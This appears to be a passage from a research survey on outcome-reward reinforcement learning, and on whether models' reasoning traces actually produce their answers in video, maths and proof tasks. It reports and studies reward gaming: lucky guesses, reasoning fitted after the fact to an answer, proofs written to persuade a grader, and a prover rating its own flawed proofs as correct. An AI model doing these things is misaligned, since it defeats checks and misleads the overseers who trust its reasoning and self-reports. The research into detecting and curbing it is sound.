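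*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite for video questions. It examined Video-R1-7B on MMVU, a set of questions about specialist videos. In 18.4% of cases the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, while the reverse happened in only 2.5%. If those labels are accurate, the reasoning was usually the correct one when only one of them was, and the model failed to turn a sound conclusion into the right letter. So an inconsistency rate probably mixes two faults. In one, the model answers without following its reasoning, and in the other, it tries to follow its reasoning but picks the wrong option. Only the first can earn a reward that the model would have missed by following its reasoning.

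The inconsistency rate can also include traces that reach no conclusion. Cao and colleagues count these as inconsistent. By their count, a 2-billion-parameter model was inconsistent on 100% of the PuzzleVQA questions, although it answered 51.1% of them correctly. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model of this size did better on the same puzzles when it wrote no trace.

### Whether agreement shows reliance

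If an answer contradicts the trace's conclusion, the model did not copy it from there, but the trace may still have affected the answer through an intermediate result, as the first section explained. Agreement is even weaker evidence of whether the trace drove the answer, since even explanations that Li and colleagues' models wrote after answering could match the answers perfectly.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested both properties on the same models. They gave multiple-choice questions about objects and their positions to five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. In one test they replaced the trace with a short filler sentence, so the model had to answer at once. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and rose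 by five or six points in the other two. Most of these questions evidently did not require a written trace.

In another test they started the trace with a false statement, such as that the wrong side of an object faces the camera, and let the model continue. Some models still answered correctly, but often with a trace that supported the wrong option. The models that best resisted the false start were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. Others, such as Vision-R1, were more consistent because they followed the false reasoning to a wrong answer. So in this experiment consistency and causal reliance did tend to go together.

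One of the five models, VLAA-Thinker, shows why neither test is enough alone. Removing its trace changed its accuracy by no more than 1.3 points on any of the five benchmarks. Yet giving it a trace with a false opening drove the probability it assigned to the correct letter close to zero. The model could answer about as accurately without a trace, but when it had one, the trace affected its answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that their consistency measure is not a full test of what happens inside the model.

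A trace can also matter in one part and not in another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason, so that their traces contain both text and cropped pictures. When the experimenters put mistakes into the text, accuracy dropped substantially. When they replaced the crops with pictures of the wrong region, it hardly changed. A reader who saw a relevant crop next to a matching answer would naturally assume that the model had used it. (Because the experimenters compared average accuracy, they would have missed a change from one wrong answer to another.)

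### Ranking the correct rollouts

Jia and colleagues' remedy is to reward some correct rollouts more than others. For each question, a judge model reads all the correct rollouts side by side and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning, allowing ties. If $K$ rollouts are correct, a rollout that beats $b$ of the others and ties with $c$ gets the score

$$s = \frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}c}{K-1}$$

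For each correct rollout, the training program subtracts the average score of the correct rollouts from that rollout's score and adds the result to the ordinary reward of 1. Wrong rollouts still get 0.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge puts A on top, B and C level in the middle, and D at the bottom:

| Rollout | Score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 |
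| B and C | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.89 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The four wrong ones | – | 0 | −0.89 |

With the ordinary reward, all four correct rollouts would have got +1. Here, training makes D neither more nor less likely, although its answer is right. The ranking bonuses add up to zero, so the average reward is the share of correct rollouts. Once more than half are correct, a correct rollout ranked last with no ties has a below-average reward, and training makes it less likely.

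On multiple-choice questions, this reduced inconsistency to 3.12%, below its level before training, and raised accuracy to 58.7%. On open questions, inconsistency was 2.75%, compared with 14.71% after ordinary training. Ranking also did better than two ways of scoring each rollout separately. With ranking, 54.7% of responses across the five benchmarks were both right and consistent, compared with 52.3% when the same judge graded rollouts one at a time and 46.8% when a model scored individual steps. Part of the advantage may come from steadier rewards. When the researchers repeated the judging on the same responses, rewards varied 38% less with ranking than with separate grades.

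On the open questions, accuracy was 44.7% with or without the ranking, although the traces matched the answers much more often with it. The model may have started to follow its reasoning, or it may have learned to write reasoning that fits the answer it would have given anyway. A judge that reads finished responses would reward both. Jia and colleagues did not alter any traces, so their results don't show which happened.

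### Rewarding consistency directly

Cao and colleagues rewarded agreement between trace and answer more directly. They trained a small classifier on about 90,000 labelled examples to estimate whether a trace supports its answer, and added that estimate to the training signal. On PuzzleVQA, right answers with consistent traces rose from 62.6% to 73.6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses, and right answers with inconsistent traces fell from 12.9% to 2.9%. Total accuracy rose by about one point, so, as with ranking, training mostly changed which traces accompanied the right answers.

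Rewarding consistency more strongly can lower accuracy. On CVBench, ordinary training gave 77.8% accuracy, with 8.1% of responses inconsistent. Adding the classifier's score straight to the reward lowered inconsistency to 1.2%, but also lowered accuracy to 76.1%. Cao and colleagues suggest that late in training most rollouts for a question are equally right or wrong, so the comparison between them depends mainly on consistency. When they normalised the two rewards separately before combining them, accuracy was 78.2%, but inconsistency fell only to 7.4%.

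In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) use a slowly updated copy of the model as the checker. Their questions show a video of someone doing a task and ask for the next action from a list. The copy reads the question, the video and the trace, and assigns a probability to the model's answer. Correct rollouts with relatively high probabilities earn a bonus. Consistency, as GPT-4.1 judged it, was 57.9% after ordinary GRPO and 82.4% with this method. Accuracy on the hardest test rose from 46.7% to 53.4%.

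About half of that gain in consistency came from removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Chen and colleagues included in their standard GRPO setup. Removing the penalty, with no consistency bonus, raised consistency to 70.0%. They argue that the penalty applies mostly to the trace, which is much longer than the answer, so the answer can improve while the trace stays close to what the starting model would have written. If so, the length of the answer relative to the trace affects consistency for a reason unrelated to guessing. A variant in which the copy had to produce the answer itself reached 86.4% consistency but only 49.4% accuracy on the hardest test.

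*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reducing the reward that models get for guessing on multiple-choice questions. The method cuts each reasoning trace partway through, often after 80% of its length, and has the model finish it several times with slight noise added to the image. The bonus is larger when the completions give fewer different answers. This improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.9 points with GRPO and by 7.7 points with RLOO, a related algorithm that had done poorly without it.

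Human reviewers also checked 100 correct answers per benchmark and found faulty reasoning behind 25.0% of them before training and 21.2% after. That comparison did not include a model trained with the ordinary reward, so the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general.

Wang and colleagues varied the format in training. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, accuracy rose by 12.0 points when they trained with open-ended questions and by 5.6 points when they trained with multiple-choice options. Some of that gap arises because correct guesses shrink the measured gain. If a model guesses among four options whenever it can't solve a problem, a 12-point gain in problems solved raises accuracy by only 9 points. The rest could arise because training rewarded correct guesses, as they believe, but they don't report how much the answers relied on the reasoning or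 how often they were consistent with it in either version.

Huang and colleagues' method, Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning, works only with options. After the model has written its trace and answered, the training program shuffles the options, keeps the trace, and asks for the answer again. Two right answers earn a bonus of 1, one right answer out of two earns 0.9, and two matching wrong answers earn 0.3. A sound trace followed by a slip can therefore still earn most of the bonus. The table gives the results on MMVU, where the starting model had learned from worked examples:

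| Training | Judged consistent | Same answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 82.3% | 31.4% |
| Then GRPO | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| Then the new method | 82.8% | 74.6% |

GRPO lowered one measure and raised the other, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores after shuffling to traces that end with a phrase like "the answer is C". Shuffling puts a different option under C, so a model that copies the letter changes its answer. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, the model trained on worked examples kept its answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four options. This low score suggests that the model relied heavily on its trace, but on the final letter rather than the reasoning.

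A model could also ignore its trace, choose from the video each time, keep its answer after every shuffle, and collect the full bonus whenever it was right. This could also happen with the other two checks, because Chen and colleagues' copy receives the video as well as the trace, and Wang and colleagues' model still has the image when it finishes a shortened trace. All three checks reward answers that stay stable when the trace is held fixed. To reward causal reliance on the trace, the training program would also have to change the trace and check that the answer changes with it.

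## Numerical answers in mathematics: right results from broken derivations

Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds once in a thousand tries. Even so, a model can reach a right answer through a faulty derivation. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people read the derivations behind 403 right answers to AIME and other mathematics problems, all from a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. The readers found faulty reasoning behind 152 of them, or 38%.

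The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on about 9,000 problems. The researchers sampled four responses to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the responses and proposed a list of error types. Four annotators with mathematical training then classified the faulty solutions and could add types to the list.

| Fault behind a right answer | Cases | Example |
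|---|---|---|
| Unchecked preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, but the solution is $x = 2$ |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule true for all $n$ |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | Writes the right answer after confused working that doesn't lead to it |
| Unproved assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the largest one happens to be |
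| Harmless errors | 15 | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

(These add up to 131. The 152 comes from a separate table of the annotators' labels.)

In one Miracle Step, the model solves a wrong equation, gets $x = -827$, and on the next line writes $x = 73$, the correct answer. In a longer example, it has to find every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ that satisfies a given equation. It tries two simple pairs, and both fail. Then, without giving a reason, it writes the right answer, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, and checks it only for $n = 1$. Its argument that no other pair works contains a mistake that would also rule out the right pair. But this pair is a natural one to try third, so the two failures may have helped the model find it.

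Across this model and a second one that the annotators also checked, 14% of right answers on MATH-500 had faulty reasoning, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. The share was highest on OlympiadBench even though its answers include formulas, equations and functions, which are the hardest to guess. The difficulty of the problems probably matters more than how easy the answers are to guess. When a problem asks for all solutions, a model can also find every one without proving that there are no others.

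### Recall and informed guesses

To find out how the model got these answers, Mang and colleagues made it answer without writing anything first and recorded its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. For AIME, 64 random numbers would include it 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems where its solution had contained a Miracle Step, compared with 63% where its solution had other faults.

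Mang and colleagues suspect memorisation, since a model that saw a problem and its answer during its initial training on text might remember the number without being able to reconstruct the derivation. They describe this evidence as correlational, and one of their own examples looks more like an informed guess about the kind of number to expect than like a memory. The task, an AIME problem, is to count the stack sizes, up to 2,024 tokens, for which the second player can win a certain game. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518, roughly a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024. The correct answer, 809, is about two fifths.

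Recall defeats a low guessing rate because it doesn't depend on how many answers are possible. Suppose that with probability $r$ the model retrieves the right number whatever its trace says, and that otherwise it follows the trace. If sound and flawed traces would lead to right answers at rates $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ without recall, then with recall

$$\alpha = r + (1-r)\,\alpha_0, \qquad \beta = r + (1-r)\,\beta_0, \qquad \alpha - \beta = (1-r)(\alpha_0 - \beta_0)$$

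In the exact-number case from the multiple-choice section, 30% of traces are sound, $\alpha_0$ is 0.95 and $\beta_0$ is 0.01. Without recall, 2% of the rewarded rollouts have a flawed trace. If the model recalls the answer half the time, 55% do, the same share as for blind guesses on true/false questions. Informed guesses have a similar effect if the model can make them without a sound trace.

### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

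Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer teaches sound reasoning anyway. The first section gave the result of their theorem, and the proof is short:

1. If a share $p$ of the traces are sound, meaning accurate and complete, the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$.
2. In a large group, the average advantage is $(\alpha - \mu)/\sigma$ for sound traces and $(\beta - \mu)/\sigma$ for flawed ones.
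3. Since $\mu$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the advantage of sound traces is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$, and that of flawed traces is negative.
4. Each update therefore makes sound traces more likely, so $p$ rises.

The proof assumes that $\alpha > \beta$, which Wen and colleagues call *logical coherence*. It also assumes *stable advantage estimation*, which means that the group is large enough for its averages to be reliable and that its rewards are not all the same.

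Guessing and recall can both weaken the logical coherence assumption. Blind guessing narrows the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but doesn't close it, as long as a sound trace is more likely than a guess to give the right answer. Recall can close it, because if the model always retrieves the right answer, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Every rollout then gets the same reward, so the second assumption fails too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from earlier training can happen to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce flawed traces.

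A wrong answer key can reverse the inequality, because a sound derivation then earns nothing. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically defective.

Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem only compares averages, and training can still reinforce a particular kind of flawed trace. Here is an invented mixture for one question:

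| Trace | Share of rollouts | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 95% | +1.20 |
| Flawed, then jumps to a remembered answer | 10% | 80% | +0.89 |
| Flawed, and follows its own error | 60% | 1% | −0.75 |

Flawed traces overall end in a right answer only 12% of the time, so the logical coherence condition holds by a wide margin and their average advantage is negative. Yet training strengthens the jumps nearly as much as the sound traces. The proof works for any property that correlates with right answers. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" with "long" in the proof to explain why traces grow during training.

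Their experiments use a stricter version of a common measure. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gives the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if a judge model also accepts its reasoning. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses pass both checks, it is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose a model is right in 4 of 10 attempts, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. With $K = 5$, Pass@K is 98%, while CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, is 50%. The distinction matters most when $K$ is large. A program that guessed a random integer from 0 to 999 each time would answer about 64% of AIME problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

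Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. By ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as $K$ grew, and sometimes passed it. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model's training data predates that competition, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, which the base model could often solve in a few tries, and there was no gain on Minerva, which has many physics problems and more free-form answers.

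They also tracked a training run of their own. The share of right answers that had sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately, as the theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model got nearly every easy training question right, but a substantial part of its reasoning was still flawed. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a group of hard examples on which the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout training. So the evidence supports the direction the theorem predicts on average, but reasoning can improve slowly, and on some questions it may not improve at all.

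### Grading the derivation

Mang and colleagues tried to speed this up by grading the derivation. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric listing what a valid solution must establish, whatever its method. The criteria might include checking for division by zero and having each step follow from the last. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores, then used that model's scores in place of the right-or-wrong reward.

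Gemini also judged the results. It found these numbers of faults behind right answers:

| Fault | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Harmless errors | 67 | 118 |

On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The chance of at least one right answer, regardless of reasoning, rose from about 58% to 84%. Solutions also became longer, and Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to the added detail.

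The annotators' labels show a smaller improvement. In their sample, the number of right answers with sound reasoning rose from 251 with the answer reward to 304 with the rubric reward, while the number with flawed reasoning barely changed, from 152 to 153. Accuracy works out at about 61% with the answer reward and 69% with the rubric reward. The fall in Miracle Steps may still be real, because the mix of faults can change while the total stays the same. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader and counted the faults, and its fault counts exclude any solution to which it had given full marks. It was also too strict, since the annotators considered 93 of the 388 solutions it rejected to be sound.

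A much smaller comparison, with only 45 test questions, points the same way. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model's traces were valid most often, 60% of the time, when rewards for individual steps made up 90% of the total reward and the final answer made up 10%.

### Scoring answers and steps separately

In 2025, models produced right answers far more often than rigorous derivations. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark that turns proofs of inequalities into questions with short answers. Former medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its 200 new test problems. Some problems ask for a constant, such as the largest $C$ for which $a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. Others ask which relation holds between two expressions and offer six options. One judge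 model checks the answer, and four others check the derivation for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, improper rounding and miscalculations. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five checks.

OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to 62.5% of the problems, but only 8.0% of its solutions were fully correct. For Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6.0%. The newer o3 gave fewer right answers, 37.0%, but had the highest share of fully correct solutions, 21.0%, which rose to about 31% with a higher length limit.

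The benchmark also allows a rough comparison of formats. Averaged over the models:

| Answer format | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 47.4% | 4.5% | 9% |
| One of six relations | 39.0% | 5.5% | 14% |

A blind guess gets the relation right one time in six and almost never gets the constant, yet the derivations behind correct constants were slightly worse than those behind correct relations. This counts against treating a hard-to-guess answer as a guarantee of a sound derivation. In the example above, a model can set $a = b = 1$, which gives $2 \ge C$, and answer 2. That answer is correct, but the model has proved nothing about other values of $a$ and $b$. The comparison is not evidence that asking for numbers harms reasoning, because the problems differ as well as the formats.

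Newer models do better, although no 2026 results on the same problems allow a direct comparison. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects research-level problems that require a proof, many with follow-up questions that have a definite answer. In the 2026 version, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions and gave complete solutions to 49% of the main problems. Part of this gap arises because the follow-up questions can require less than the main problems. For example, one main problem requires a formula that counts certain graphs for every $g \ge 2$, while its follow-ups require only the numbers at $g$ = 3, 8 and 10,000. The follow-up score also covers only the 45 of 77 problems that have follow-up questions.

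A September 2026 physics study by Yeadon and colleagues found far fewer serious faults. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 79 questions with numbered steps and a final answer, excluding multiple-choice and simple recall questions. Physicists and AI models checked the solutions for false statements, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error. In eight of these, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach. Seven errors were in side remarks, and another seven were calculation or algebra mistakes that didn't affect the requested answer. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer.

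Both of those answers had few plausible values, even though the questions were not multiple choice. One question asked, in part, whether a quantity in a model of a violin goes up or down when a mute is added. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the question was about a frequency, which also falls. The other question asked how many values in a list are below 14. The model wrongly treated two of them as equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both are below 14 and the count was still right. If the question had asked for the values themselves, the same mistake would have made the answer wrong.

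The drop from 38% flawed in Mang and colleagues' small model to 16% here can't all be progress, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error, whereas a missing step is enough to fail a solution on IneqMath. They also tested how well eight judge models could separate flawed from clean solutions when the answer was right. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and showing the models the reference answer raised it by only 0.01. Any soundness rate that depends on a judge model is therefore uncertain unless people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

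### When a broken derivation still produces the answer

A faulty derivation may still be what led the model to its answer. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a point goes through six rounds of moves. Each round reflects it in the $x$-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the $y$-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the problem is to find where it started. The model mistook each move for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any two rounds return a point to where it was. The reasoning is invalid, but each pair of coordinates in it follows from the one before, so if an experimenter changed one pair, the answer would probably change too.

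The fault types therefore differ in what they suggest about whether the model used its written reasoning to get the answer. Numerical coincidences and conclusions from a few cases often look like real, if bad, methods for getting the answer. In a Miracle Step such as the jump from −827 to 73, the visible working does not lead to the answer, so the model probably got it some other way. Miracle Steps made up only 21 of the 131 classified cases. Even for those, the direct-answer test shows only that the model could often reach the answer without a trace, not that it ignored the trace.

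A model may also write a better derivation to fit a number it already has. In a crude case from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave a model a word problem about plastic spoons and told it to produce the reasoning of a student who arrives at the wrong answer 4. The model correctly derived 10, then added that the package held 10 − 6 = 4 spoons, although there is no 6 in the problem. A more skilful model could hide the fitting, and when its target number is correct, it could do so with a valid derivation. That derivation would get full marks under a rubric even though it had no effect on the answer. The fall in Miracle Steps after rubric training therefore can't by itself show that the model had come to depend on its derivations.

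To test whether a model relies on its written reasoning, an experimenter has to change that reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) describes a method that suits numerical answers. A model writes a confident partial solution with a subtle flaw, such as treating overlapping events as mutually exclusive, and stops just before the final calculation. Because the planted text never states a final answer, the tested model can't copy one. In the counting problem from the first section, the text might give 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 and leave only the addition. A model that then answers 53 has followed the reasoning. One that answers 47 may have noticed the mistake and corrected it in writing, or may have ignored the text, so the experimenter would have to read what it wrote next to tell which.

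Yu and colleagues still provide the most direct evidence on whether models rely on their written reasoning in this kind of mathematics. Their measure of causal importance more than doubled as a small model trained on the hardest MATH problems, and the model's traces became longer, clearer and more detailed. But a flawed derivation can also score well on that measure.

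## Proofs: rewarding the argument itself

A derivation with a broken step can still end in the right number, but it isn't a valid proof, so rewarding proofs should stop faulty arguments from earning credit. However, a reasoning model works in its trace before submitting a proof, and the reward depends only on the proof. The proof's steps have to hold, but the trace may contain a different argument, a wrong one, or none at all.

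In the counting problem from the first section, the trace might add the counts of multiples of 3 and of 5 and subtract the overlap, while the submitted proof lists 47 numbers and rules out the other 53. A grader would accept that proof regardless of what the trace contained.

Proofs are hard to grade, so some developers ask the model only whether a theorem is true, some train a model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose, and some have the model write proofs that a program can check.

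### Prove or disprove

In *DeepTheorem*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned theorems into questions with two possible answers. They collected 121,000 theorems and had a language model write variants of each one. If the original theorem is true, each variant must be either true or false. For example, if a theorem concludes that $x > 1$, one variant might conclude that $x > 0$ and another that $x < 1$. The model being trained reasons about one statement and ends with "proved" or "disproved". It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

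This again lets a model guess correctly half the time. The variants limit guessing only in the tests, where a model must judge every version of a theorem correctly to pass. With about three versions per theorem, random verdicts would pass 11% to 17% of the time, depending on the test set. In training, each statement earns its own reward, so a random verdict is still rewarded half the time. Even if training rewarded a model only for judging every version correctly, that would curb only random guessing. A model that remembers that the count is 47 could still judge "exactly 47", "more than 40" and "fewer than 45" correctly without proving anything.

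The tests also included a score from GPT-4o for the quality of the written proofs. The table compares models that learned by imitating worked proofs with models that learned by reinforcement learning, averaged over three test sets:

| Parameters | Verdicts: imitation | Verdicts: reinforcement learning | Proof quality: imitation | Proof quality: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 27.8 | 35.9 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
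| 3 billion | 30.0 | 38.5 | 19.3 | 23.6 |
| 7 billion | 32.9 | 47.2 | 25.2 | 34.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the smallest model gave better verdicts but no better proofs. The larger models improved on both, so proofs can improve even when only the verdict is rewarded.

One published example shows how the reward can miss a flawed proof. The problem is whether, for a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with integer coefficients, more than $n$ integers can return to their starting values after $P$ is applied $k$ times. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly submitted the single word "disproved", with its whole proof in the trace. Zhang and colleagues call the proof a clear and correct disproof, but its central claim, that at most $n$ integers eventually enter a loop when $P$ is applied repeatedly, is false. For $P(x) = x^2 - 2$, which has degree 2, five integers eventually enter a loop: −2,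 −1, 0, 1 and 2.

A model may not need to write a proof to judge whether a statement is true. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained some models to write a proof before judging a statement in propositional logic, and others to answer immediately. All the models learned from worked examples instead of rewards, and the tests used statements with longer proofs than those in training. Writing a proof helped on sets with a wide variety of statements. On the set with the longest proofs, however, a 7-billion-parameter model did up to 50 percentage points better without writing one, partly because models writing proofs often failed to finish. Models also sometimes reached the right verdict after writing an invalid proof.

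Guessing the verdict is not enough if the model must also supply a proof that a program can check. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* describes a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences that accepts only a formal proof of the conjecture or of its negation. The best model settled 147 of them.

### A model that grades proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade prose proofs and used its grades to reward a second model that writes them. The grader, which they call a verifier, reads the problem and the proof but not the trace. It lists any faults, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores:

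$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ the verifier's.

The verifier is itself a reasoning model, and its answer is one of only three scores. It can give the right score for a bad reason, for example by inventing a fault in a proof that has a different one. Shao and colleagues noticed this and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier listed exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so before this training it had been giving some right scores for bad reasons. The real improvement may be smaller, though, because the meta-verifier's ratings were also the training signal.

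The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. When the researchers first asked it to do both at once, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

Now $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A valid proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and explains why, and 0 if the model rates it perfect.

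This puts some of the checking into text that earns reward, when it could otherwise have stayed hidden in a trace. For the hardest problems, the model also improved its proofs over several rounds, starting each new attempt from an earlier proof and an analysis of its faults. Readers can therefore see much of the reasoning that connects one attempt to the next, although each attempt still has its own ungraded trace.

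In these searches, the model kept 64 candidate proofs per problem and stopped when one passed 64 separate checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's judgement, but they don't show how much of the success came from the trace and how much from the proof.

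### Proofs that persuade the grader

The main objection to this kind of reward is that it may teach a model to persuade the grader. A proof that confidently skips its hardest step earns full reward if the grader misses the gap. When a problem is hard, even a good grader can reward more invalid proofs than valid ones. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs are valid, and the grader accepts 95% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 2,000 proofs, it would accept 95 valid ones and 190 invalid ones, so two thirds of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. Graders may well be worse than this, since the eight judge models in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study did only slightly better than chance at finding flawed solutions with right answers.

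One way to catch more flaws in a proof is to check it many times. If each of 64 checks independently missed a flaw 90% of the time, all of them would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same model makes all the checks. If it doesn't recognise a certain kind of mistake, it may miss that mistake every time.

Shao and colleagues also kept retraining the verifier on new proofs as the proof writer improved. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the human markers. It ran many checks on each proof, used the meta-verifier to review any reported faults, and labelled the proof correct if no real fault turned up. This works well against invented faults, but the meta-verifier reviews only faults that a check has reported. A flawed proof that passes every check therefore becomes a training example of a correct proof, which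 could make the verifier more likely to miss similar faults. The researchers say the automatic labels agreed well with experts in spot checks.

More specific instructions can help too. The verifier's instructions require a model to prove any published result it cites, which rules out one easy way to skip a step. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes training a small model on about 5,000 olympiad-style proof problems with marking schemes, much like the rubrics Mang and colleagues used for numerical problems. *FaithSieve* (2026) goes further by breaking a prose proof into single steps, each with its assumptions and goal, so that formal evidence can help check each one. A persuasive style should matter less when the grader judges one small step at a time.

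The strongest reply is to stop using models to judge proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests models on 250 pairs of formal proofs, with an error planted in one proof of each pair. It concludes that the models' limitations make a mechanical check necessary for the final verdict.

### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if the proof's commands establish the theorem. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write Lean proofs. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise.

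Two other models produced the examples used to prepare the large model. A general model explained in words how to split a hard theorem into smaller claims, called lemmas, and wrote those in Lean with the proofs left blank. A small prover filled in the blanks. Each example combined the explanation with the finished proof, so the large model learned from traces that included a plan for the proof.

During reinforcement learning, however, the proofs often departed from the plans. Lean doesn't check the trace, so the model lost no reward for this. Ren and colleagues added a reward early in training that penalised proofs for leaving out lemmas from the plan. They report that this made the model more accurate, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures. Following the plans evidently helped, but a reward for valid proofs had not been enough to make the model do so.

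A valid Lean proof can also contain very little reasoning. For the counting problem, a single command can make Lean test all 100 numbers. A reader would then learn more from a trace that explains the overlap than from the proof, even if the model didn't use that explanation. A proof has room for the reasoning, but Lean's automatic commands often let the model leave it out.

Lean rejects many attempts that rest on good ideas. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that failed proofs often start sensibly, then break because the model leaves out a step, picks an unsuitable command or cites a lemma that doesn't exist. Training then favours sound traces less, because fewer of them earn the reward. Suppose again that 30% of traces are sound, but that only a fifth of those produce a proof that Lean accepts, and that flawed traces never do. Sound traces then get an average advantage of +0.59 and flawed ones −0.25,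 compared with +0.65 and −0.28 for true/false questions. So a strict checker can weaken the average preference for sound traces about as much as guessing on true/false questions does, although in this case it never rewards a flawed trace.

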